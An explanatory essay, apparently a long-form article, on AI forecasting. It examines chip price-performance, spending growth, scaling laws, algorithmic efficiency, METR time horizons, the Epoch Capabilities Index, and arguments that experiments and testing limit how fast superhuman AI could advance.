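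A longer comparison makes the average more believable. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over the nine years. But this compares only two chips, both of which Nvidia designed for this kind of work.

Coyle and Hampton's figures for graphics processors imply a gain of only about 21% a year between 2015 and 2022. Much of the gap probably comes from counting different operations. Coyle and Hampton counted calculations on 32-bit numbers, the traditional format. Epoch counts the multiplications that AI chips do for neural networks, using special circuits that work on shorter, less precise numbers. So part of the recent progress came from chips built to do one kind of arithmetic very well, and it would not help a program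 that needs another kind. Epoch also uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

### How much of the growth was bought?

The total amount of AI computing has grown far faster than its price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which is a doubling every seven months. That is 1.72 doublings a year, while a 49% yearly gain in price-performance is 0.58 of a doubling. On these figures, cheaper computing accounts for about a third of the growth and higher spending for the other two-thirds. Given the confidence intervals, spending's share could be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths.

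These two rates measure slightly different things. The 3.3 figure is based on 8-bit operations from 2022 onward, converted into H100 equivalents. The 49% figure starts in 2023 and is based on operations multiplied by the number of bits each one handles. Epoch AI also describes the 3.3 figure as growth in total capacity but fitted it to quarterly chip sales, which can grow at a different rate. For 2025, it estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled while newly installed computing grew 2.7-fold.

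The spending figures behind the 49% allow a cleaner comparison, because they cover the same chips over the same quarters. Spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. The growth divides as follows, with the last column again comparing doublings:

| Period | Spending | Computing per dollar | Computing sold | Share of growth due to spending |
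|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | × 7.1 | × 1.06 | × 7.6 | 97% |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | × 2.2 | × 2.4 | × 5.3 | 48% |
| Whole period | × 15.9 | × 2.5 | × 40 | 75% |

So increased spending accounted for about three-quarters of the growth. In the first half of the period, it accounted for almost all of the growth, and total AI computing grew very quickly even though the technology on sale hardly improved. The second half was much closer to Kurzweil's picture, with better chips contributing about as much as extra spending.

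Even three-quarters may be too low an estimate of the share due to spending. Measured in 8-bit operations, Nvidia's B300 chip is no faster than the earlier B200, and it costs more. Yet in the price-performance series, the B300 delivers about a third more computing per dollar than the B200, presumably because that series counts its faster 4-bit arithmetic. Counting 8-bit operations throughout would bring the share due to spending closer to four-fifths.

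Growth has since slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth during 2023. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Spending on AI chips cannot keep growing at its past rate. Another 16-fold rise from the level at the end of 2025 would take it to $3.8 trillion a year, and a second would take it to about $61 trillion, roughly half of the world's current annual output. At the past rate, spending would reach that level in 2031. Long before then, the growth of AI computing would have to slow towards the growth of price-performance, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to something like 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *AI chip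 sales* also leaves out servers and data centres, so total spending is higher than these figures.

### What the steady trend cost

Moore's law depended on growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared the rate at which chip density grew with the research that went into it. The rate stayed fairly steady from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but sustaining it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. (They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.) Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by roughly half every ten years, to about an eighteenth of what it was in the early 1970s.

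Computing still improved exponentially despite this decline, because the industry hired the extra researchers. But the steady growth is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's view that advances in computing speed up further advances, since the industry needed many more people even with better design tools. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed, the doubling time would have lengthened. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore also assuming that research effort will keep growing, whether it comes from people or from AI systems that can do their work.

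Factories became more expensive too. Nagy and colleagues cite the investor Steve Jurvetson, who wrote in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, which is tenfold per decade. Chips could still get cheaper because each new factory made far more transistors than the last. But a company can recover that cost only if it sells far more chips, so the market has to keep growing to justify the next factory. AI has recently supplied that growth. The surge in AI spending that inflates the figures for total computing also pays for the next generation of chips, so a fall in that spending would probably slow improvements in price-performance as well, after a delay.

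### Physical limits

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything with a given amount of energy can change from one state to another, and therefore how fast it can compute. Nagy and colleagues mention this limit as one reason the historical trends might eventually fail. A limit on energy use is easier to compare with real chips. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

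By Epoch's figures, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second on 700 watts, or about 4 × 10^−14 joules per operation. That is some 15 million times Landauer's minimum, so energy efficiency can double at most 24 more times. The actual number is smaller because the circuits erase more than one bit per operation. Even so, 20 doublings at two years each would take 40 years, which extends well past most of the dates in this dispute. Kurzweil's reckoning puts 33 doublings between one brain and ten billion, so 20 would not be enough unless the machines also used thousands of times more electricity. Engineers could in principle avoid Landauer's limit with reversible circuits, which erase almost nothing, but nobody has made a competitive computer that way.

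Progress can slow long before it reaches these limits. Dennard scaling ended around 2004, when chips were much further from Landauer's minimum than they are now. Leakage current and heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and the industry needed a different kind of chip to resume fast growth.

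## Does more computing produce more machine intelligence?

A computer that runs the same program a thousand times faster reaches the same answer, only sooner. So a forecast of superhuman machines also needs an account of how extra computing would produce better thinking. Several critics accepted most of what Kurzweil claimed about chips but thought his forecast failed at this step.

### The objection from software

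In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, described a "reverse Moore's Law" in software: as processors get faster, programs get slower and more bloated until they use up the gain. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop, far faster in every respect, needed all night. Many programs do more than twice the work when they handle twice the data, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections. Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts conflict. Lanier saw no evidence that hardware could outpace these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

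The laptop story is weaker evidence than it seems, because the newer machine had far more to index. But Lanier had a point, because outside a few fields such as chess, where a faster machine can search more moves, programmers in 2000 did not know how to make a program more intelligent by giving it a better processor.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected more specifically that nobody could write the necessary software without first understanding human cognition in depth. They expected this understanding to come slowly because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". A memory chip repeats one transistor billions of times, whereas evolution has refined each circuit in the brain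 separately. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling thought the brake also applied to cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers answered that a new theory sometimes makes the world simpler, as Newton's did.

Allen and Greaves also expected that neither copying the brain nor building an equivalent from scratch would succeed by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by a project that studies AI forecasts, objects that Allen and Greaves did not measure how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without both measures, calling progress slow does not rule out success by 2045.

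Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later, arguing that the complexity brake overstates how much there is to understand. He estimated that the brain's design takes up tens of millions of bytes in the genome, far too few to specify 100 trillion connections individually, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. Experience adds a great deal of information, but AI systems can learn from experience too. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This example refutes the claim that software never improves, but intelligence, unlike a planning problem, has no precise goal for an algorithm to aim at.

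Trained neural networks have since worked better than any other method. A neural network is a fairly short program that applies a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to its input. In training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's output with examples and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Because the network's skills develop during this training, people only have to write the training procedure, and more computing can go into more parameters and examples without anyone writing much more code.

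Each of the three arguments is therefore partly right. Lanier was too pessimistic when he dismissed the idea that a neural network might become intelligent if it grew large enough, but he was right that progress needed new ideas. One was the transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models use. Allen and Greaves were wrong that deep understanding had to come first. Engineers built capable systems without a theory of cognition, and still cannot fully explain how those systems reach their answers. The complexity brake may well slow brain research, but AI mostly avoided it.

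Kurzweil came closest to predicting the result, but he expected brain scans to supply many of the methods, and they supplied few. His point about compact designs has held up better, since the code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the parameters it produces. But a short design can still take a long time to find.

### How much error does ten times the computing remove?

Researchers train language models to predict the next word in a text and measure the error with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Over a very wide range, the loss follows a simple formula known as a scaling law:

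L = L₀ + k × C^(−b)

Here *C* is training compute, the number of operations used to train the model. *L₀* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant *k* depends on the training method, and *b* sets how quickly the rest of the error falls. A fit by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), implies a *b* of about 0.15. With that value, and a removable error that starts at 1, the formula gives:

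| Training compute | Removable error | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Every tenfold increase in computing cuts the removable error by 29%, so halving that error takes about a hundred times as much computing. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a common estimate for notable models, the removable error shrinks by 19% a year. Keeping that percentage steady requires exponential growth in computing. A company that instead added its starting amount of computing each year would take nine years to reach its first tenfold increase and another ninety to reach its second.

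People buy models for what they can do, however, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for the link between training compute and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family differ greatly in training compute but hardly at all in training method, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of compute.

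The horizon grew roughly as a power of training compute, across about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had split each model's compute between model size and training text. Growth levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Whitfill and his co-authors don't consider two families decisive, and they estimated many of the horizons from scores on other tests. Still, this is about the most direct evidence available that more compute, with little else changed, produces a model that can do longer tasks.

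### Algorithmic efficiency

Companies also learn to do more with the computing they have. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the computing, efficiency has tripled. Researchers multiply efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", the amount of computing the old methods would have needed for the same result.

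Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published language models, that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This became the standard figure, and several later estimates agree with it surprisingly well:

- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.6-fold a year.
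- *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from prices. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After the researchers removed the effects of cheaper hardware and of competition between sellers, about threefold a year remained.
- Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold a year from their work on time horizons.

Other estimates differ greatly from these. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, now guesses about tenfold in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold.

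Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's 1.6 leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. Ho's ten also includes post-training, which the older estimates largely miss. This is the later stage in which companies teach a model skills such as reasoning and following instructions. The figure of 60 measures how quickly the most efficient way of *matching* an existing capability improves. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because the follower can train on the leader's output. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute.

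The data are also thin. Some estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of AI models, and a few of these lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. More elaborate statistical models need stronger assumptions. Ho admits that one of his own papers wrongly assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and that Parker Whitfill has shown this could make the estimated growth rate much too high or much too low.

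A deeper problem is that experiments accounted for only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate results gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlapped, so together they were worth only 7.9-fold. Even with allowances for untested methods, the total stayed under a hundredfold.

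They found much of the missing gain when they varied the amount of computing. As computing increased, the transformer's error fell faster than that of the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, which means the transformer has a larger *b* in the scaling law. By Ho's reading of their results, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as the transformer at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in computing.

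Suppose nobody had invented anything after 2017 and companies had just trained ever larger transformers, with computing growing 4.1-fold a year. Efficiency would have risen about 1.8-fold a year measured against the LSTM, but not at all measured against the 2017 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct up to 2023, counted in doublings: the transformer, and a better division of computing between larger networks and more training text.

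These conclusions depend on extrapolating from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters. The results must hold across another five or six orders of magnitude to reach 10^23 operations, roughly the trend for notable models in 2023, and the leading models of that year used even more computing. The finding also fits the most recent period poorly. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and better data is a likelier explanation for that improvement.

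If Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, though, progress in algorithms depends partly on progress in computing. Some of the best algorithms help only on bigger computers, so a slowdown in computing would also reduce measured algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that the supply of computing for experiments limits how fast researchers find better algorithms. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable.

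### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anything from a few seconds to many hours. It pays experienced people to do them and records how long they take. Then it runs each AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

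The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish in minutes. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can take over any four-hour stretch of someone's job, because METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and the people it times lack an employee's knowledge of the project.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, but 89 days measured from 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter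 horizon, which requires success 80% of the time.

AI has progressed faster than at least one careful forecaster expected. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in March 2026.

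METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are that long. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and a handful of results can change the estimate greatly. In June 2026 METR said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, and it has published no horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Nobody can therefore say whether the horizon is still doubling every four months for the newest models.

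### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids dependence on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. No single benchmark works for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. But benchmarks overlap. If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's scores link the other two. Epoch fits one formula to all the results at once:

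expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Each model gets a capability *c*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Psychologists use the same method to compare people who took different exams. The formula determines only the differences between models, so Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

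On this scale GPT-4 scores about 126 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, about 142. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, and an Epoch update from September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress on the index sped up once, around the time companies began to train models to reason in steps, and has been close to linear since. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, so it also rises if companies train their models to do well on tests in ways that don't carry over to real work.

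### Linear or exponential?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew 61-fold. These are two descriptions of the same 29 months of progress:

| Model | Released | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | not published |

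METR's curve is Epoch's curve with the logarithm of the horizon in place of *c* and the logarithm of the task's length in place of *d*. The index therefore behaves much like the logarithm of a time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon grows exponentially. This is why the index column increases by addition and the horizon column by multiplication. A 61-fold increase in the horizon is about six doublings, so each doubling corresponds to roughly four index points. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every three and a half months, close to what METR and others have found. On the same conversion, Astra's horizon would be around 60 hours. Two models are too few to establish the conversion rate, and METR's present tasks could not be used to check the result.

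The same progress appears to be running out when it is measured in a third unit, reliability per step. For example, a model that makes one fatal mistake in every 100 steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If training halves the error rate to one in 200, the model has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task. The time horizon has doubled, but reliability per step has risen only from 99% to 99.5%, and it can never pass 100%. The diminishing returns of the scaling laws can also coexist with exponential growth in the time horizon, because each time the error rate falls by a given percentage, the length of task the model can finish is multiplied by the same factor.

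The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially therefore has no definite meaning without a unit. The index doesn't provide one because its zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. A model that scores 160 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 80, and a constant percentage growth rate in the score would mean nothing. The time horizon does have a true zero, so a doubling has a precise meaning in hours of human work. But a two-hour task doesn't necessarily take twice the intelligence of a one-hour task, since it may just be two one-hour tasks in a row.

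The choice of unit need not change the forecast date, because a machine crosses the threshold of superhuman intelligence on the same day whatever the unit. A forecaster who extends the straight line on Epoch's index and one who extends the exponential on METR's chart will name the same year, provided they put the threshold at matching points on the two scales. Nobody knows which index score marks the threshold, or whether it corresponds to tasks that take a person a month, a year or a whole career. Going from a month to a forty-year career takes about nine doublings, which would take three years at four months each and about five at the older pace of 196 days.

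## Why might testing and implementation set the pace?

Nine more doublings of the time horizon would take three years only if AI companies keep producing better models as quickly as they do now. Each better model depends on ideas that somebody had to test, and testing takes time. Perhaps it always will, however clever the person or machine doing it.

The writer Kevin Kelly turned this thought into an argument against a sudden Singularity. Kelly (2008), in *Thinkism*, gave that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

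1. Progress depends on knowledge that nobody can extract from existing data.
2. The missing knowledge comes from trials, such as experiments, prototypes and failures.
3. Trials take time, and faster thinking does not shorten them.
4. The trials therefore set the pace of progress.

Kelly argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers do not contain the answer. Finding it requires experiments on living cells, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he adds that experiments produce contradictory data, which scientists can sort out only with more experiments.

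He was criticizing a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories. The proteins arrive two days later and assemble themselves into a device that can build better devices, with no time allowed for failed attempts.

Kelly's argument is about what a superhuman machine could achieve once it existed. He does not dispute Kurzweil's date, since he thinks it very possible that such a machine will appear by 2045 or long before. His argument gives a reason to expect the machine later only if it also applies to AI research, where the third premise is weaker. A study of aging in mice has to wait for the mice to age, but most AI experiments are computer programs, which faster chips can speed up even though faster thinking alone cannot.

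### How would anyone test it?

James Bach, a consultant who teaches software testing, had raised a related objection a year earlier in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007). He asked how anyone would test a machine that redesigns itself. Testers compare what a program does with a description of what it should do. Nobody has such a description of intelligence, so people could mistake an imitation for the real thing. Bach said he would not take the Singularity seriously until he saw "a workable test plan".

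Bach also argued that nobody could ever write such a plan, because a program able to take over from humanity would need an even more masterful program to debug it, which would need another, and so on without end. This does not hold in general, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A laptop can multiply two large primes in an instant to confirm a factorisation that took other computers months. The designers of a chess program can measure its strength by having it play, even if it beats all of them.

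Other abilities, such as those measured by METR's time horizon, are harder to check. To find out whether a model can do tasks that take a person a month, METR needs tasks of that length and people who will spend months doing them. If the horizon doubles every four months, the human time needed for each new test task doubles at the same rate. METR could not complete a human comparison in time for tasks that would fill a whole career.

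But an AI company can release a model without testing it properly, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. The lack of a test plan therefore delays only companies that insist on knowing whether their last change worked. The others save time at first, but they may build the next version on a fault they have not noticed.

Bach predicted that the resources needed to keep increasingly complex technology working would approach infinity, but nothing like that has happened since 2007. A milder suggestion he made in replies to readers has held up better. He hoped that many small reliability problems would act as a "brake", slowing progress while engineers solved them one at a time. The question is then how much delay these problems cause.

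### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a task that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which only some steps get faster. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip on its page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Riding a horse to the shop and back takes two hours, and the shopping takes one. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. Even with instant travel, it would be only three times as fast.

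For the general formula, let the old process take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that becomes *s* times faster. That part now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a team improves an AI system in 12-week cycles, spending four weeks on design, six on runs and tests, and two on review. The team needs 20 cycles, and each builds on the one before.

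| Change | Design | Runs and tests | Review | Whole cycle | Speed-up | 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 | 240 weeks |
| Design 10 times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 168 |
| Design 1,000 times faster | 0.004 | 6 | 2 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 160 |
| Design 10 times faster, half the tests | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 108 |

Design takes a third of the original cycle, so faster design alone cannot speed up the work by more than a factor of 1.5. Making design ten times faster achieves most of that gain, and runs and tests then fill 71% of the cycle. Making design another hundred times faster would save less than three days per cycle, while halving the time spent on tests would save three weeks. A team with very fast designers should therefore have them work on the tests.

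Amdahl's law also assumes that the work stays the same. Designers who think ten times faster could instead still spend four weeks on each cycle and do 40 weeks' worth of thinking. Each cycle would still take 12 weeks, but if the better designs cut the number of cycles from 20 to 10, the project would take 120 weeks instead of 168. (With 14 cycles, it would also take 168 weeks.) The law limits how much time faster thinking can save within a cycle, but it does not determine how many cycles a project needs, which is what much of the dispute with Kelly is about.

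### Is the missing knowledge already in the data?

Kelly's critics argue that people overlook much of what they could infer from evidence they already have. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to his essay, lists inventions that came much later than they could have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody used one to discover cells until the seventeenth century. A cleverer mind might find similar missed opportunities today.

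These examples show that people miss good ideas, but they are weaker evidence that the ideas would have worked without trials. The Montgolfier brothers sent up an empty balloon and later one carrying animals before any person flew. Lens makers needed centuries of practice to make lenses good enough for a useful microscope.

Einstein's general theory of relativity is a better example. It explained a small oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The supplement argues that careful thinkers therefore had good reason to accept it before astronomers tested it on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919. It says the wait for that test was eight years, but that counts from Einstein's 1911 prediction, which gave half the correct figure for how much the Sun bends starlight. He finished the theory only in November 1915. He found the error by reasoning, before anyone had measured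 the effect. Still, he could check the theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had been recording the planet's movements for about two centuries.

Some fields allow a learner to get further with existing data than others. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that static records can provide feedback too. Chess players study a grandmaster's published game by guessing each move and then checking it against the one played. An AI could learn about social behaviour in a similar way from the enormous record of online conversations. But Sotala grants that physics would probably need new experiments.

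Sotala also cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters do well, and they soon find out whether each forecast was right. Court judges and clinical psychologists, who seldom get such clear feedback, do badly. Among people, at least, intelligence and long experience don't make up for a lack of feedback.

Existing data also cover only the questions that somebody happened to ask. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, mentions computer science results suggesting that learners who choose their own questions can learn at a fundamentally different rate. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a new alloy cracks, to the nearest degree, within a 1,000-degree range. She needs about ten tests if she can choose each temperature to halve the remaining range, but a thousand or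 more if she has only old records of tests at random temperatures. Even a perfect reasoner could not get the answer from ten random records, except by luck or from a theory of how alloys crack.

### Can a computer replace the experiment?

Simulation has already replaced some trials. According to the supplement, some AI systems learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned by studying human games and then playing against itself. Sotala notes that this works so well because Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly.

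Where scientists know the laws that govern a system, they can often rely on simulation in the same way. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and uses computer models to check its stockpile, though scientists tested those models against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. If scientists do not know the laws, as with ageing, a simulation contains only their guesses, and a faster computer works out the consequences sooner. Kelly argues that someone then has to check the model against the real system, at the pace that system runs. *Think Twice* agrees that models need physical checks but adds that researchers can reuse whatever parts pass, so they need fewer trials as their models improve.

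Protein folding is a good test case because both Kelly's essay and Yudkowsky's paper discuss it. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes. It can predict in minutes a shape that laboratories often took months or years to determine, which counts against Kelly. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. Yudkowsky expected that if pure thinking could solve protein folding, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon, but it has not. This is only weak evidence against him, because he was imagining a superintelligence that could also do the rest of the design.

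Simulation can fail even when the laws are known. In a weather forecast, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every two days, each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the useful forecast by only about a week. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that extra computing power doesn't help predict events beyond some point in the future, because uncertainty dominates.

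Sotala replies that people may be a long way from that limit. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead. So better reasoning can make accurate predictions possible further ahead with the same information, although the organisers still had to wait for the events to learn who was right.

### Many trials at once

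Researchers can also save time by running trials side by side. *Think Twice* describes an automated system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments simultaneously.

Running trials in parallel saves time only when the trials do not depend on one another. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), explains this limit with the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A job takes at least as long as its critical path, however many processors work on it. One processor needs 1,023 steps to add up 1,024 numbers, while 512 processors adding pairs at the same time need only ten rounds. But extra processors are little help in calculating how three stars move under one another's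 gravity, because each position depends on the previous one.

The engineer with the alloy can shorten her critical path by running more tests in parallel. If each test takes a week, repeatedly halving the range takes ten weeks and ten samples. She could test 31 evenly spaced temperatures in the first week and 31 more in the second, within the right gap between neighboring temperatures, for a total of two weeks and 62 samples. Or she could test every degree at once and finish in a week with about a thousand samples.

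Better test design can sometimes save time without the extra cost. The supplement suggests combining many tests so that the results arrive together, though they are harder to interpret. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples is contaminated. A technician could find it by repeatedly halving the group, which takes ten tests in a row. Or she could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools, one for each digit. The first pool gets a drop from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. She still runs ten tests, but she runs them all at once and waits for results only once. The positive pools show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, and the other digits are 0.

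She can do this because she knows all her questions in advance, whereas researchers often need the result of one experiment to suggest what to ask next. Yudkowsky calls this dependence "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. He also observes that Intel has not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that its most valuable discoveries depend on earlier ones. Running trials in parallel also does not shorten any single trial, so a thousand one-year studies all started today would still take a year.

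The Second World War showed how much extra money and people can speed up innovation. *Think Twice* lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as wartime innovations, and guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not have time to find out which method of making bomb material would work, so they developed several in parallel. But the guess probably overstates the wartime speedup, since engineers had built working radar and flown a jet aircraft before the fighting began.

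### Will the slow steps stay slow?

Yudkowsky argues that experiments are slow partly because nobody has had much reason to speed them up. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking must be slowing the work more than their instruments are. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute of telescope time. If thinking became fast and cheap, people would invest in speeding up whichever step had become the slowest.

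His evidence from closed laboratories is weaker than it looks. Cultures grow overnight and machines run unattended, so researchers may well be waiting for a result while their laboratory is dark. AI companies run their chips day and night, so by the same test AI research looks more like astronomy.

The supplement gives the Human Genome Project as an example of people working to remove their own bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a slow step can become much faster. But the project still took 13 years because the better equipment was not available at the start.

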